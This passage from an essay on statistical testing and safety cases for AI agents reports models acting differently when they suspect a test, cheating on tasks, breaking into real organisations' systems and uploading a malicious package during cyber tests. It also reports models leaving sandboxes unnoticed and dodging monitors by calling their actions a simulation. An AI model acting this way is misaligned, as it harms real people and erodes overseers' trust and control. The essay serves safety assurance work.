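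Testing the missing kind of session takes much less effort. With 368 clean sessions on database moves, the company can show that the failure rate there is at most 1%, and with 3,688 clean ordinary sessions, that the rate there is at most 0.1%. Each limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The overall limit is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.12%.

Another bound applies if the tests include every kind of session and no kind is more than twice as common in deployment as in the tests. The probability of failure in deployment is then at most twice that in the tests. A company that is unsure who its customers will be should therefore test many tasks that are rare now. Neither bound covers attackers, because the frequency of their prompts is not specified.

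Both bounds also require the company to sort sessions into groups. Hardly any two tickets have the same wording, so without groups the distance between last year's tickets and next year's is close to 1, and a bound that uses that distance is useless. The company could group tickets by programming language and by the access they require, but it then has to assume that the agent fails equally often on old and new tickets within a group. That assumption can be wrong if the groups leave out something that affects failures. For example, if the agent's failures depend on whether a stray key is in the repository, the failure rate could triple while the mix of programming languages stays the same.

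### Models that suspect a test

An agent that can tell tests from real work may behave differently in each, even on identical tasks. Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic figure of about 29% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so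 the increase is only a rough indication of a trend.

Suppose the coding agent suspected a test in 96% of the company's 3,000 clean sessions and showed no sign of suspicion in the other 120. If customers' sessions arouse no suspicion, only those 120 resemble deployment. They support an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or about 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 sessions without signs of suspicion, which at the same rate would take about 75,000 sessions in all. Even 2.5% may be too low if the tasks that arouse no suspicion are the easiest, or if the agent sometimes suspects a test without saying so in its reasoning.

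This calculation excludes every session in which the agent suspected a test. This is cautious, but it may discard good evidence, because an agent that suspects a test may still behave as it would have otherwise.

In at least one experiment, a model's belief that it was being tested affected how often it cheated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A test that Fable 5.2 recognized as clearly as this one could therefore understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The effect may also be smaller when a model only suspects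 it is being tested, since an announcement is a stronger cue.

Anthropic looks in its models' internal activations for the effect of believing that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, got a score that, read literally, means the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behavior. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

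A model may behave better or worse in tests than in deployment. In simulations of a hacking exercise, Anthropic found that its models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that the systems or people involved were not real. Anthropic thinks this conclusion makes harmful actions more likely. A model like that would behave worse in tests than in deployment if it could tell the two apart.

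The company could measure the effect on its own agent by running each task with and without a cue that the task is a test. This comparison is uninformative for rare violations. If neither version produces a violation in 3,000 sessions, the cue might reduce the failure rate by a factor of five or not at all. The company would have to measure the cue's effect on something more common, such as forbidden shortcuts, and then assume that the effect on credential violations is about the same.

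### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In September, Anthropic published a fuller account and added a fourth incident, found in transcripts that the first search had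 missed.

A specification for these tests, written like the one for the coding agent, would have wrongly listed "no internet access" under the environment. The resulting statistics would have applied to an environment nobody intended to test.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, well below a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, but the figure probably depends mostly on how rarely a model could get online and also failed to reach its intended target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for the same type of test. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

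Anthropic also rebuilt the conditions in simulation, with a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the program that runs the simulation tries to provoke bad behavior. It also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment, which matters as much as the 33% when setting a limit on the overall failure rate. A model that fails in 33% of such sessions adds about 0.003 percentage points to the overall failure rate if they make up 1 session in 10,000, but 0.33 points if they make up 1 in 100, which is more than three times what the coding agent's company tolerates.

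According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models misbehaved less often because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The lower rates would carry over to deployment only if improved training caused them.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had told the models that nothing was real. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript and added evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

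*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from simulated versions of AISI's own test. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the coding agent, this means counting every violation, whatever the agent wrote about its surroundings. This rule can only raise the measured violation rate, so it can't make a false clearance more likely.

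Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of these incidents. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The incidents, like the database moves, therefore came from a kind of session that had not been tested. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

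### Updates, new tools and changing users

Even if the transport assumption holds at release, it can fail later when the company updates the model, gives it new tools or finds new customers.

A newer model may be less safe than an older one. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 4.8 took a severely harmful action in 39% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so about twice as often. Small changes in training can also matter. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a limit instead of getting around it. The version without these exercises did only slightly worse in Anthropic's evaluations at the time, within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. After further experiments, Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's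 misbehavior. A quick comparison before and after an update can miss a change like this, so the company should repeat the full test of 2,995 sessions for each new version, which takes about half a day on a hundred machines.

New tools can change results just as much without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If a company tests an agent with a plain command line and a customer later connects it to a specialised toolkit, the limit established in testing no longer applies.

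A change in customers can raise the failure rate even if the agent and its tools stay the same. The agent that uses a stray key in 1% of the sessions where it could find one has a failure probability of 0.1% when one in ten repositories contains such a key. If the company gains less careful customers and that share rises to three in ten, the failure probability rises to 0.3%.

### Sampling from real traffic

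The most direct way to make testing more like deployment is to take the test tasks from real use. The coding agent's specification already uses last year's tickets for internal work. With customers' permission, the company could also take a random sample of their recent sessions and rerun the tasks in copies of the same repositories.

It could also check whether its existing tests cover what customers do. If it samples 3,688 customer sessions and all are of kinds it has tested, it can say with 97.5% confidence that at most 0.1% of sessions are of an untested kind. If it has also run 3,688 test sessions without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of customer sessions will fail, assuming the tested kinds come up about as often in the tests as in use. Classifying a session takes much less work than running one, so this is one of the easier improvements to make.

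But a new product has no traffic to sample, and a similar product's traffic comes from different customers. A sample also reflects only past use, so the company has to keep updating it. The copies need dummy credentials and stand-ins for outside services, any of which may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### Replaying recorded sessions

Another way to make tests realistic is to start the agent in the middle of a recorded session and see what it does next. The recorded part is genuine, so the agent has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic did this with transcripts of its incidents, placing several models at the point just before the original model took a harmful action and sampling one turn.

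The results varied widely between transcripts. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time on the Mythos 5 transcript and about half the time on the Opus 4.7 transcript, but almost never on the transcript of an unreleased research model. A tester who had only the Mythos 5 transcript would have greatly overestimated how often Opus 5 declines.

Replays also showed that a single good outcome is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. The research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

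Anthropic doesn't treat replays as reliable estimates of how often a model would misbehave. The model under test has to continue from another model's actions, some of which it might never have taken, and its behavior in one turn is weak evidence of how it would behave over a session of several hundred. Replays of incidents are also selected from the worst moments. They can be used to estimate how likely a violation is once a session reaches such a moment, but the company still needs to know how often sessions reach one.

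Fully simulated sessions avoid the problem of borrowed actions but are easier for the model to recognize as fake. A language model writes the human messages in Anthropic's simulations, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way. If the tested model correctly concludes from this that the situation is fake, the tester learns less about how it would treat real people.

### Staged release

A company can also let a small share of customers use the agent first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live usage data and repeated authorization, and that tests before release are necessary but secondary.

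If customers will eventually run 10 million sessions a year, a release to 1% of customers produces about 274 sessions a day. After 11 days without misuse, the company has the roughly 3,000 sessions it needs to put a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in real use. A much higher failure rate would show up sooner. If database moves did push the rate to 2.1%, the first misuse would come on average in the 48th session, on the first day.

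Each violation in a staged release happens to a real customer. That is acceptable for a misused credential that the company can replace within the hour, but not for irreversible harm. Early customers may also be unrepresentative. Volunteers may be more skilled or more careful than later customers, so the company should choose early customers at random if it can. Staging also does little to catch failures with a rate of 1 in 10 million, which would probably not appear until long after the agent had reached everyone.

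### Evidence from model internals

If researchers could tell from a model's activations whether it believes it is in a test, the company could count the sessions in which the agent did not suspect one, without relying on what the agent writes. The scores that cheema discusses are an attempt at this. In its study of the incidents, Anthropic says only that such analyses "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings conflicted with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state showed.

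Like a judge of violations, a detector of suspicion makes errors, and even a low error rate matters when the model is suspicious in most sessions. If the detector misses a tenth of the 2,880 suspicious sessions among the 3,000 clean ones, it labels 288 of them as unsuspecting, along with the 120 that really were. The company would then calculate its limit from 408 sessions and get 0.7% instead of 2.5%. To estimate the miss rate, the company needs sessions in which it knows what the model believed, and there is no agreed way to obtain them. For now, the model's internals are more useful for finding problems than for supporting a numerical limit.

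### Testing that continues after release

Once the agent is in use, its sessions come from the deployment distribution by definition. At 10 million sessions a year, customers run about 3,000 in less than three hours. If a reliable check finds no violations in those sessions, the company can directly claim a 0.1% limit on the violation rate for that period. To extend the limit to later sessions, it only has to assume that they will be similar.

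To notice when that stops being true, the company can use the gambling scheme from the sequential test, with the gambler now betting on violations. The gambler's money starts at one dollar and changes by the same factors as L in the worked example of Wald's test, growing tenfold with each violation and shrinking by about 0.9% with each clean session. Whenever the money falls below a dollar, the company tops it up to a dollar. Otherwise a long clean period would leave the gambler almost broke, and the scheme would react very slowly to a later change.

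Suppose the company raises an alarm when the money reaches 10 million dollars. As long as the failure probability stays at or below 0.1%, a false alarm takes at least 10 million sessions on average, so the company gets at most about one a year. If an update raises the failure probability to 1%, the alarm comes after about 1,100 sessions on average, or about an hour. By then the agent has misused about 11 credentials. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the agent is acceptable, because this test starts from the hypothesis that it is, so the company still needs the clean-run test to support its claim.

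Preventing those 11 misuses would require stopping individual sessions in time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) applies sequential testing within a single run. After each step, a second model scores how the run is going. Using past runs with known outcomes, the method estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. It stops the run if this ratio passes a threshold, set so that at most a chosen share of successful runs are ever stopped.

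Sadhuka and colleagues tried the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents, and it kept the false alarm rate below the chosen limit on all of them. On one question-answering set, with a limit of 40%, it stopped 78% of the runs that would have failed and 31% of those that would have succeeded. Using the second model's raw scores instead stopped 84% of the failing runs and 60% of the successful ones. On a mathematics set, the method cut the agent's token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

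These guarantees limit false alarms, which interrupt work, but missed violations matter more in a safety case. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, but the calibration runs must then include failures. If the company sets the limit at 5% and divides it as Sadhuka and colleagues do, it needs at least 116 runs with violations. At 1 violation in 1,000 sessions, collecting them would take about 116,000 sessions. The calibration runs must also resemble those in use, so the method still depends on a version of the transport assumption. Sadhuka and colleagues leave the detection of harmful runs to future work.

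All monitoring after release depends on noticing violations. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网 described a simulated test in which, with the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its sandbox succeeded without an alert from a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs.

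Letting a monitor read a model's reasoning as well as its actions doesn't always help. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model had described everything as a simulation in its written reasoning. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Missed violations delay the company's alarm disproportionately. If the agent's true failure probability rises to 1% and the monitor catches half of the violations, the alarm takes about 5,000 sessions instead of 1,100, and the agent misuses about 50 credentials before then. If the monitor catches only a tenth, the rate of detected violations equals the tolerated rate of 0.1%, and an alarm is unlikely for months.

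## Placing the statistical result in a safety case

The company's clean test record gives a statistical upper bound on how often the agent misuses credentials on tickets like last year's, but the decision to let it work unattended depends on much more. Several groups have proposed ways to argue for such decisions about frontier AI, and a statistical result plays a different role in each.

### How the main proposals compare

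*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types. An inability argument concludes that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument concludes that the system can't cause one given the control measures around it. A trustworthiness argument concludes that the system behaves well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers that judge the system safe.

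The coding agent's test is evidence of trustworthiness because the agent can use the working dummy keys in the test repositories, and the company measures how rarely it does. If the company added a credential filter and counted only the misuses that got past it, the result would support a control argument. An inability argument is harder to support because "any realistic setting" includes every prompt and tool an attacker might choose. For a deference argument, the company could measure how often an AI adviser clears sessions with known violations, as it did for its judge.

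Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to using safety cases in deployment decisions and share the cases they write, but they don't favor any one type of argument. In their terms, the 3,000 clean sessions are evidence for one claim, and the test distribution belongs in the scope.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a template that AISI researchers wrote for an inability argument about cyber misuse. The template's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and two claims support it. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Statistical tests for the absence of a capability apply to this claim, within the limits of the tasks and tools tested. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel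 attacks. Developers cannot randomly sample attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. In the version that Barrett, Fox and colleagues analyse, the developer has seven days to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed in 2025, is much wider. It covers safety along with other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, combines technical evidence with evidence about people and organizations, and builds on established engineering practice. A limit on credential misuse would be a small part of a safety case built on it.

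"Guaranteed Safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to model checking in its original sense. It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a calculated bound showing that the AI system meets the specification. A proof could cover failures too rare to observe in any feasible number of runs. But it would hold only in the model, and someone would still have to show that the model matches reality, much as a tester has to defend the transport assumption. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call such proposals speculative. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software.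 Simple software around the agent, such as the credential filter, is a more promising subject for proof than the AI model itself.

| Approach | Claim | Main evidence | Treatment of uncertainty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | Failure probability is at most θ on a stated distribution | Random runs | Error limits set in advance | Other hazards; deployment |
| Clymer and colleagues | The system can't or won't cause a catastrophe | Depends on the argument type | An opposing "risk case" for reviewers to weigh | Harms below catastrophe; development history |
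| Buhl and colleagues | Risk is acceptable for a stated use | Anything that bears on the claims | Developer explains its confidence in each claim | How to calculate that confidence |
| AISI template | No unacceptable cyber risk | Capability tests; monitoring for novel attacks | Eight listed defeaters | Confidence in the top claim |
| BIG argument | The whole system is acceptably safe in its context | Technical, social and ethical evidence | Rigor in proportion to risk | No single number for the whole |
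| Guaranteed Safe AI | The system meets a specification in a world model | Proof or calculated bound | Quantified inside the model | Whether model and specification are right |

The risk case in the second row is an argument that the system is dangerous. Reviewers read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected it.

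### The coding agent's case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for building and checking safety cases in which a claim may be statistical, such as "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines means 99.9%, the coding agent's target, so the company can state its result as a claim in almost the same words. The assumptions behind the result become separate claims.

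| | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company has listed the ways the agent could do serious harm | Hazard analysis, past incidents, outside review |
| 2 | The written property captures credential misuse | Hand-labelled sessions, objections from engineers |
| 3 | The failure probability on the test distribution is at most 0.001, at 95% confidence | 3,000 clean sessions |
| 4 | The runs were independent and the scoring was right | One session per ticket, inserted violations |
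| 5 | The agent fails no more often in deployment than in the tests | Sampled real sessions, staged release, monitoring |
| 6 | The company can undo a misuse before it does serious harm | Drills, access logs, records of key replacement |
| 7 | The risk from every other listed hazard is acceptable | A separate argument for each |

Statistical model checking establishes only claim 3. Random sampling can also help with claims 4, 5 and 6, for example by measuring how many inserted violations the judge catches or how often a drill succeeds. Random sampling can't show that the list of hazards is complete or that the property is the right one.

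The closest published example is *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It works through a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its products. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

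Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues allocate half of this probability to harms that involve human malice. They split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the company did not intend, so scheming may contribute at most 1 in 40,000. They require every route to harm to fall under exactly one branch so that the allocations can be added, which is stricter than necessary. The sum is a valid upper limit as long as every route falls under at least one branch, because counting a route twice only makes the total more cautious. Leaving a route out is dangerous because it could make the total too low. The draft also allows the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming through product code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks the company's own systems, though Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that they have not yet set the allocations at that level.

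Suppose the coding agent's company adopted the same three-month target. At 2,000 sessions a day, a failure probability of 0.001 means 180 misused credentials in 90 days on average. To keep the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to show that at most about 1 in 1.8 million misuses leads to such harm. The safety case would therefore depend mostly on claim 6, and even a tenfold lower θ would relax the requirement only to 1 in 180,000.

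Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target in the RobotCorp draft or assessed how confident the company should be of meeting it, and the draft lists this as an open problem. Most of the evidence for the controls doesn't exist yet either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore changed the case to support a decision about whether to pay for more controls and evidence, instead of whether to deploy the agent. An early statistical result can sensibly support the same kind of decision. Three hundred clean sessions are too few to justify deployment at θ = 0.001, but they may be enough to justify paying for the other 2,700.

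### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were true. In Assurance 2.0, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or assess how likely and how serious the residual risk is and accept it.

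Each of the seven claims has obvious defeaters. The agent may have recognized the tests, which would undermine claim 5. It may create accounts under invented names and then do damage that the property doesn't cover, which bears on claims 1 and 2. In the RobotCorp case, a less obvious defeater arises if a coding agent helped write the software used to test it. That software is then both evidence about the agent and the agent's own work, and it may miss the same problems the agent misses. The company can resolve this defeater by having people or unrelated tools write the test software, but not by collecting more clean sessions from the same software.

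People who write a safety case rarely find its worst defeaters themselves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend criticism first from within the team, then from others in the organization and finally from outsiders whose task is to find flaws. They suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be true, would do the most damage to the case and take little effort to investigate.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of a real safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. One premise was that severe harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. The reviewers countered with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without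 any stealth. This counterexample would cast doubt on the premise even if the stealth tests had been perfect.

The reviewers also found that those tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model lacked such stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. Better statistics could strengthen the support for the first claim, but the second depends on whether the tasks resemble deployment.

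*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to measure confidence by the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified, so that 9|10 means nine of ten. The count doesn't show how much the remaining defeater matters. A developer could also improve it from 1|2 to 11|12 by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigor, and recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater so that a reviewer can check them.

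### How doubt accumulates

Even after the company has dealt with every known defeater, a reviewer will have some doubt about each claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how such doubts combine in a small part of the cyber template, the promise to take the system offline within seven days. This part has seven components, all of which must be true: three claims about detection, revision and shutdown, and four assumptions that connect the evidence and claims to the conclusion.

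If the components are independent and a reviewer believes each with probability x, the probability that all seven are true is x⁷, which reaches 95% when x is 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.27%. The other method adds the probabilities that each component is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most this sum, 7(1 − x), so the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − 7(1 − x). This lower bound reaches 95% when x is about 99.29%. By either method, even 95% confidence in the whole case requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, and the seven-day promise is only a small part of the case.

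Only the product method requires independence, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a valid lower limit however the doubts are related. The two methods give similar results when each doubt is small. With 90% belief in each of seven components, the product is 48% and the lower limit is 30%, but the true figure could be as high as 90% if all the doubts came from one shared cause.

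The coding agent's case also has seven claims. If a reviewer gave claim 3 a probability of 95%, the lower limit would stay at 95% only if the reviewer were certain of the other six. If the reviewer gave each of those six a probability of 98%, the limit would fall to 83%.

It is hard to justify 99.3%, or any other number, for most of these claims. For example, a company can't count how many novel AI-enabled attacks its monitoring would catch within a day, because it has no record of such attacks. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues used illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, with some doubt about the four assumptions, the product was about 20% and the lower limit was zero. To assess individual doubts, they tried using language models as a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, but the estimates may still be inaccurate, particularly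 if the models make the same mistakes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case left point estimates out of their main findings because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

Adding up the doubts also penalizes careful authors, because splitting one vague claim into five precise ones usually lowers the calculated confidence even though it makes the case easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result upward for this reason, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion. A better way to raise confidence is to support the same claim with two different arguments. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if both assume that the tests resemble deployment, and a reviewer has 5% doubt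 about that, the second argument can't raise confidence above 95%.

### From belief to failure probability

Once a reviewer has reached a degree of belief that the failure probability is acceptable, the company may want a single number for the chance that the next session fails, to use in a larger risk calculation. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, after the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis.

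At one stage, Bishop and colleagues recall, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. To find out when this is justified, let c be the degree of belief that the failure probability p is at most θ. With probability c, the next session fails with probability at most θ. With the remaining probability 1 − c, nothing limits p, which could be as high as 1. So

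P(next session fails) ≤ cθ + (1 − c).

For c = 95% and θ = 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.000095 + 0.05, or about 5%. The second term, which comes from the remaining doubt, is more than 500 times the first. Lowering θ hardly helps, since even θ = 0 would leave 5%. To guarantee an overall failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 with θ still at 1 in 10,000, c has to be at least 99.91%.

The formula is so pessimistic because it allows for a 5% chance that the agent fails every time, even though such an agent could not have produced 3,000 clean sessions. Bishop and colleagues therefore also calculate the worst case for a reviewer who states a belief before testing and then sees n clean runs. The table applies their result to the coding agent, with θ = 0.001.

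| Belief before testing that p ≤ 0.001 | Limit for the next session before testing | Limit after 3,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.137% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.109% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.101% |

The clean record brings even the sceptic's limit close to 0.1%, provided that the runs were independent, the judge would have noticed violations, and deployment resembles the tests. Suppose the sceptic is 95% sure of these assumptions after seeing the results. If any of them is false, the record may be no evidence of safety, so the sceptic has to allow for a violation in every session in that case. The overall limit for a session in deployment is then 0.95 × 0.137% + 5%, or about 5.1%. More clean sessions can't reduce this 5% and can even increase it, because a judge that never flags anything also produces a clean record.

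A safeguard that still works if the assumptions fail can lower the limit. If the reviewer were certain that a filter stops the misuse in at least 99% of the sessions where the agent attempts it, the worst case would be 1% instead of 100%. The limit would then be 0.95 × 0.137% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.18%. Any doubt about the filter would need its own term in the sum.

The test's 95% confidence level can't serve as c because it isn't a degree of belief. After the same 3,000 clean sessions, two reviewers ended at 62% and about 99% belief, for which the simple formula gives 38% and just under 1%. Using the confidence level instead gives 5%, which is wrong for both reviewers.

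The two quantities do sometimes nearly coincide. Bishop and colleagues write that a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure has a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, and they explain this as a 1% probability that the true value is higher. That is correct for someone who initially considers every failure probability equally likely. After n clean runs, this person's belief that p ≤ θ is

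1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹.

The only difference from the confidence level is the extra 1 in the exponent, which would explain why they need 4,602 runs when the standard test needs 4,603. Even this person shouldn't use the simple formula, which gives 1.1%, because it is meant for someone who can state only one belief about p. The full calculation puts the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,604, or about 0.02%.

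The company can keep the 95% figure in claim 3. If a decision-maker also wants a degree of belief, whoever supplies it should state the belief held before testing and the reasons for it.

### Whether testing can carry the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't assure critical systems. They classify failure rates of about 10⁻³ as weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ as modest and 10⁻⁹ as strong. They consider valid statistical testing very demanding even at 10⁻³, because of its conditions on sampling, test environments and scoring. Aircraft reach much lower rates because engineers understand and check the design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is already 95% confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failure. Under worst-case assumptions about the rest of the assessor's prior beliefs, the probability that the system runs another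 10n hours without failure is at least about 96%.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can now have that kind of confidence in a machine learning system, because its workings are too opaque. They recommend relying on the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler safeguards that engineers can understand. Their advice doesn't rule out statistical model checking, because the coding agent's θ is at their weakest level, where testing is at least feasible, and the company can test the agent and its safeguards together. But their argument counts against using the method alone for catastrophic harms, for which acceptable rates would be far lower.

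Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to build up evidence over time. Tests support the first year of use, when few copies are running, and each year's record then supports a larger deployment the next year. Koopman objects that early users bear more risk. They reply that the estimated risk is acceptable from the start and only falls afterwards. Frequent updates are a more serious obstacle for AI agents, because the earlier record is weaker evidence about each new model.

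Bloomfield and Rushby are also cautious about calculating numbers for a whole safety case. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, they would use such calculations mainly for less critical systems. To establish a probability, they would make it an explicit claim in the argument instead of attaching a confidence figure to the finished case. Claim 3 follows this advice.

Feakins and colleagues object instead that most proposals for frontier AI justify a system only after developers have built it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. A safety case should therefore begin with the first design choices and continue until the system is retired, covering, for example, what went into the training data and how training might encourage deception. They also criticize the AISI template for directly citing evidence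 that the system poses no risk of novel attacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. A company would make the same mistake if it supported a claim of "no unacceptable risk" with 3,000 clean sessions and no such argument.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports their point about development. A reviewer who read a record of the company's decision to leave out the training exercises on accepting limits would have learned something that the evaluations at the time did not show. Still, careful development doesn't show how often the finished agent fails. Feakins and colleagues accept testing as one part of the argument, so the disagreement is mainly about how far the argument can rely on it. Development records can also give a reviewer grounds for the prior belief about the failure probability that the calculations above need.

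### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt doubts that companies should make safety cases their main form of public disclosure. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and the company probably won't stop if the argument fails. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects all the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report, which would not have to state a level of risk.

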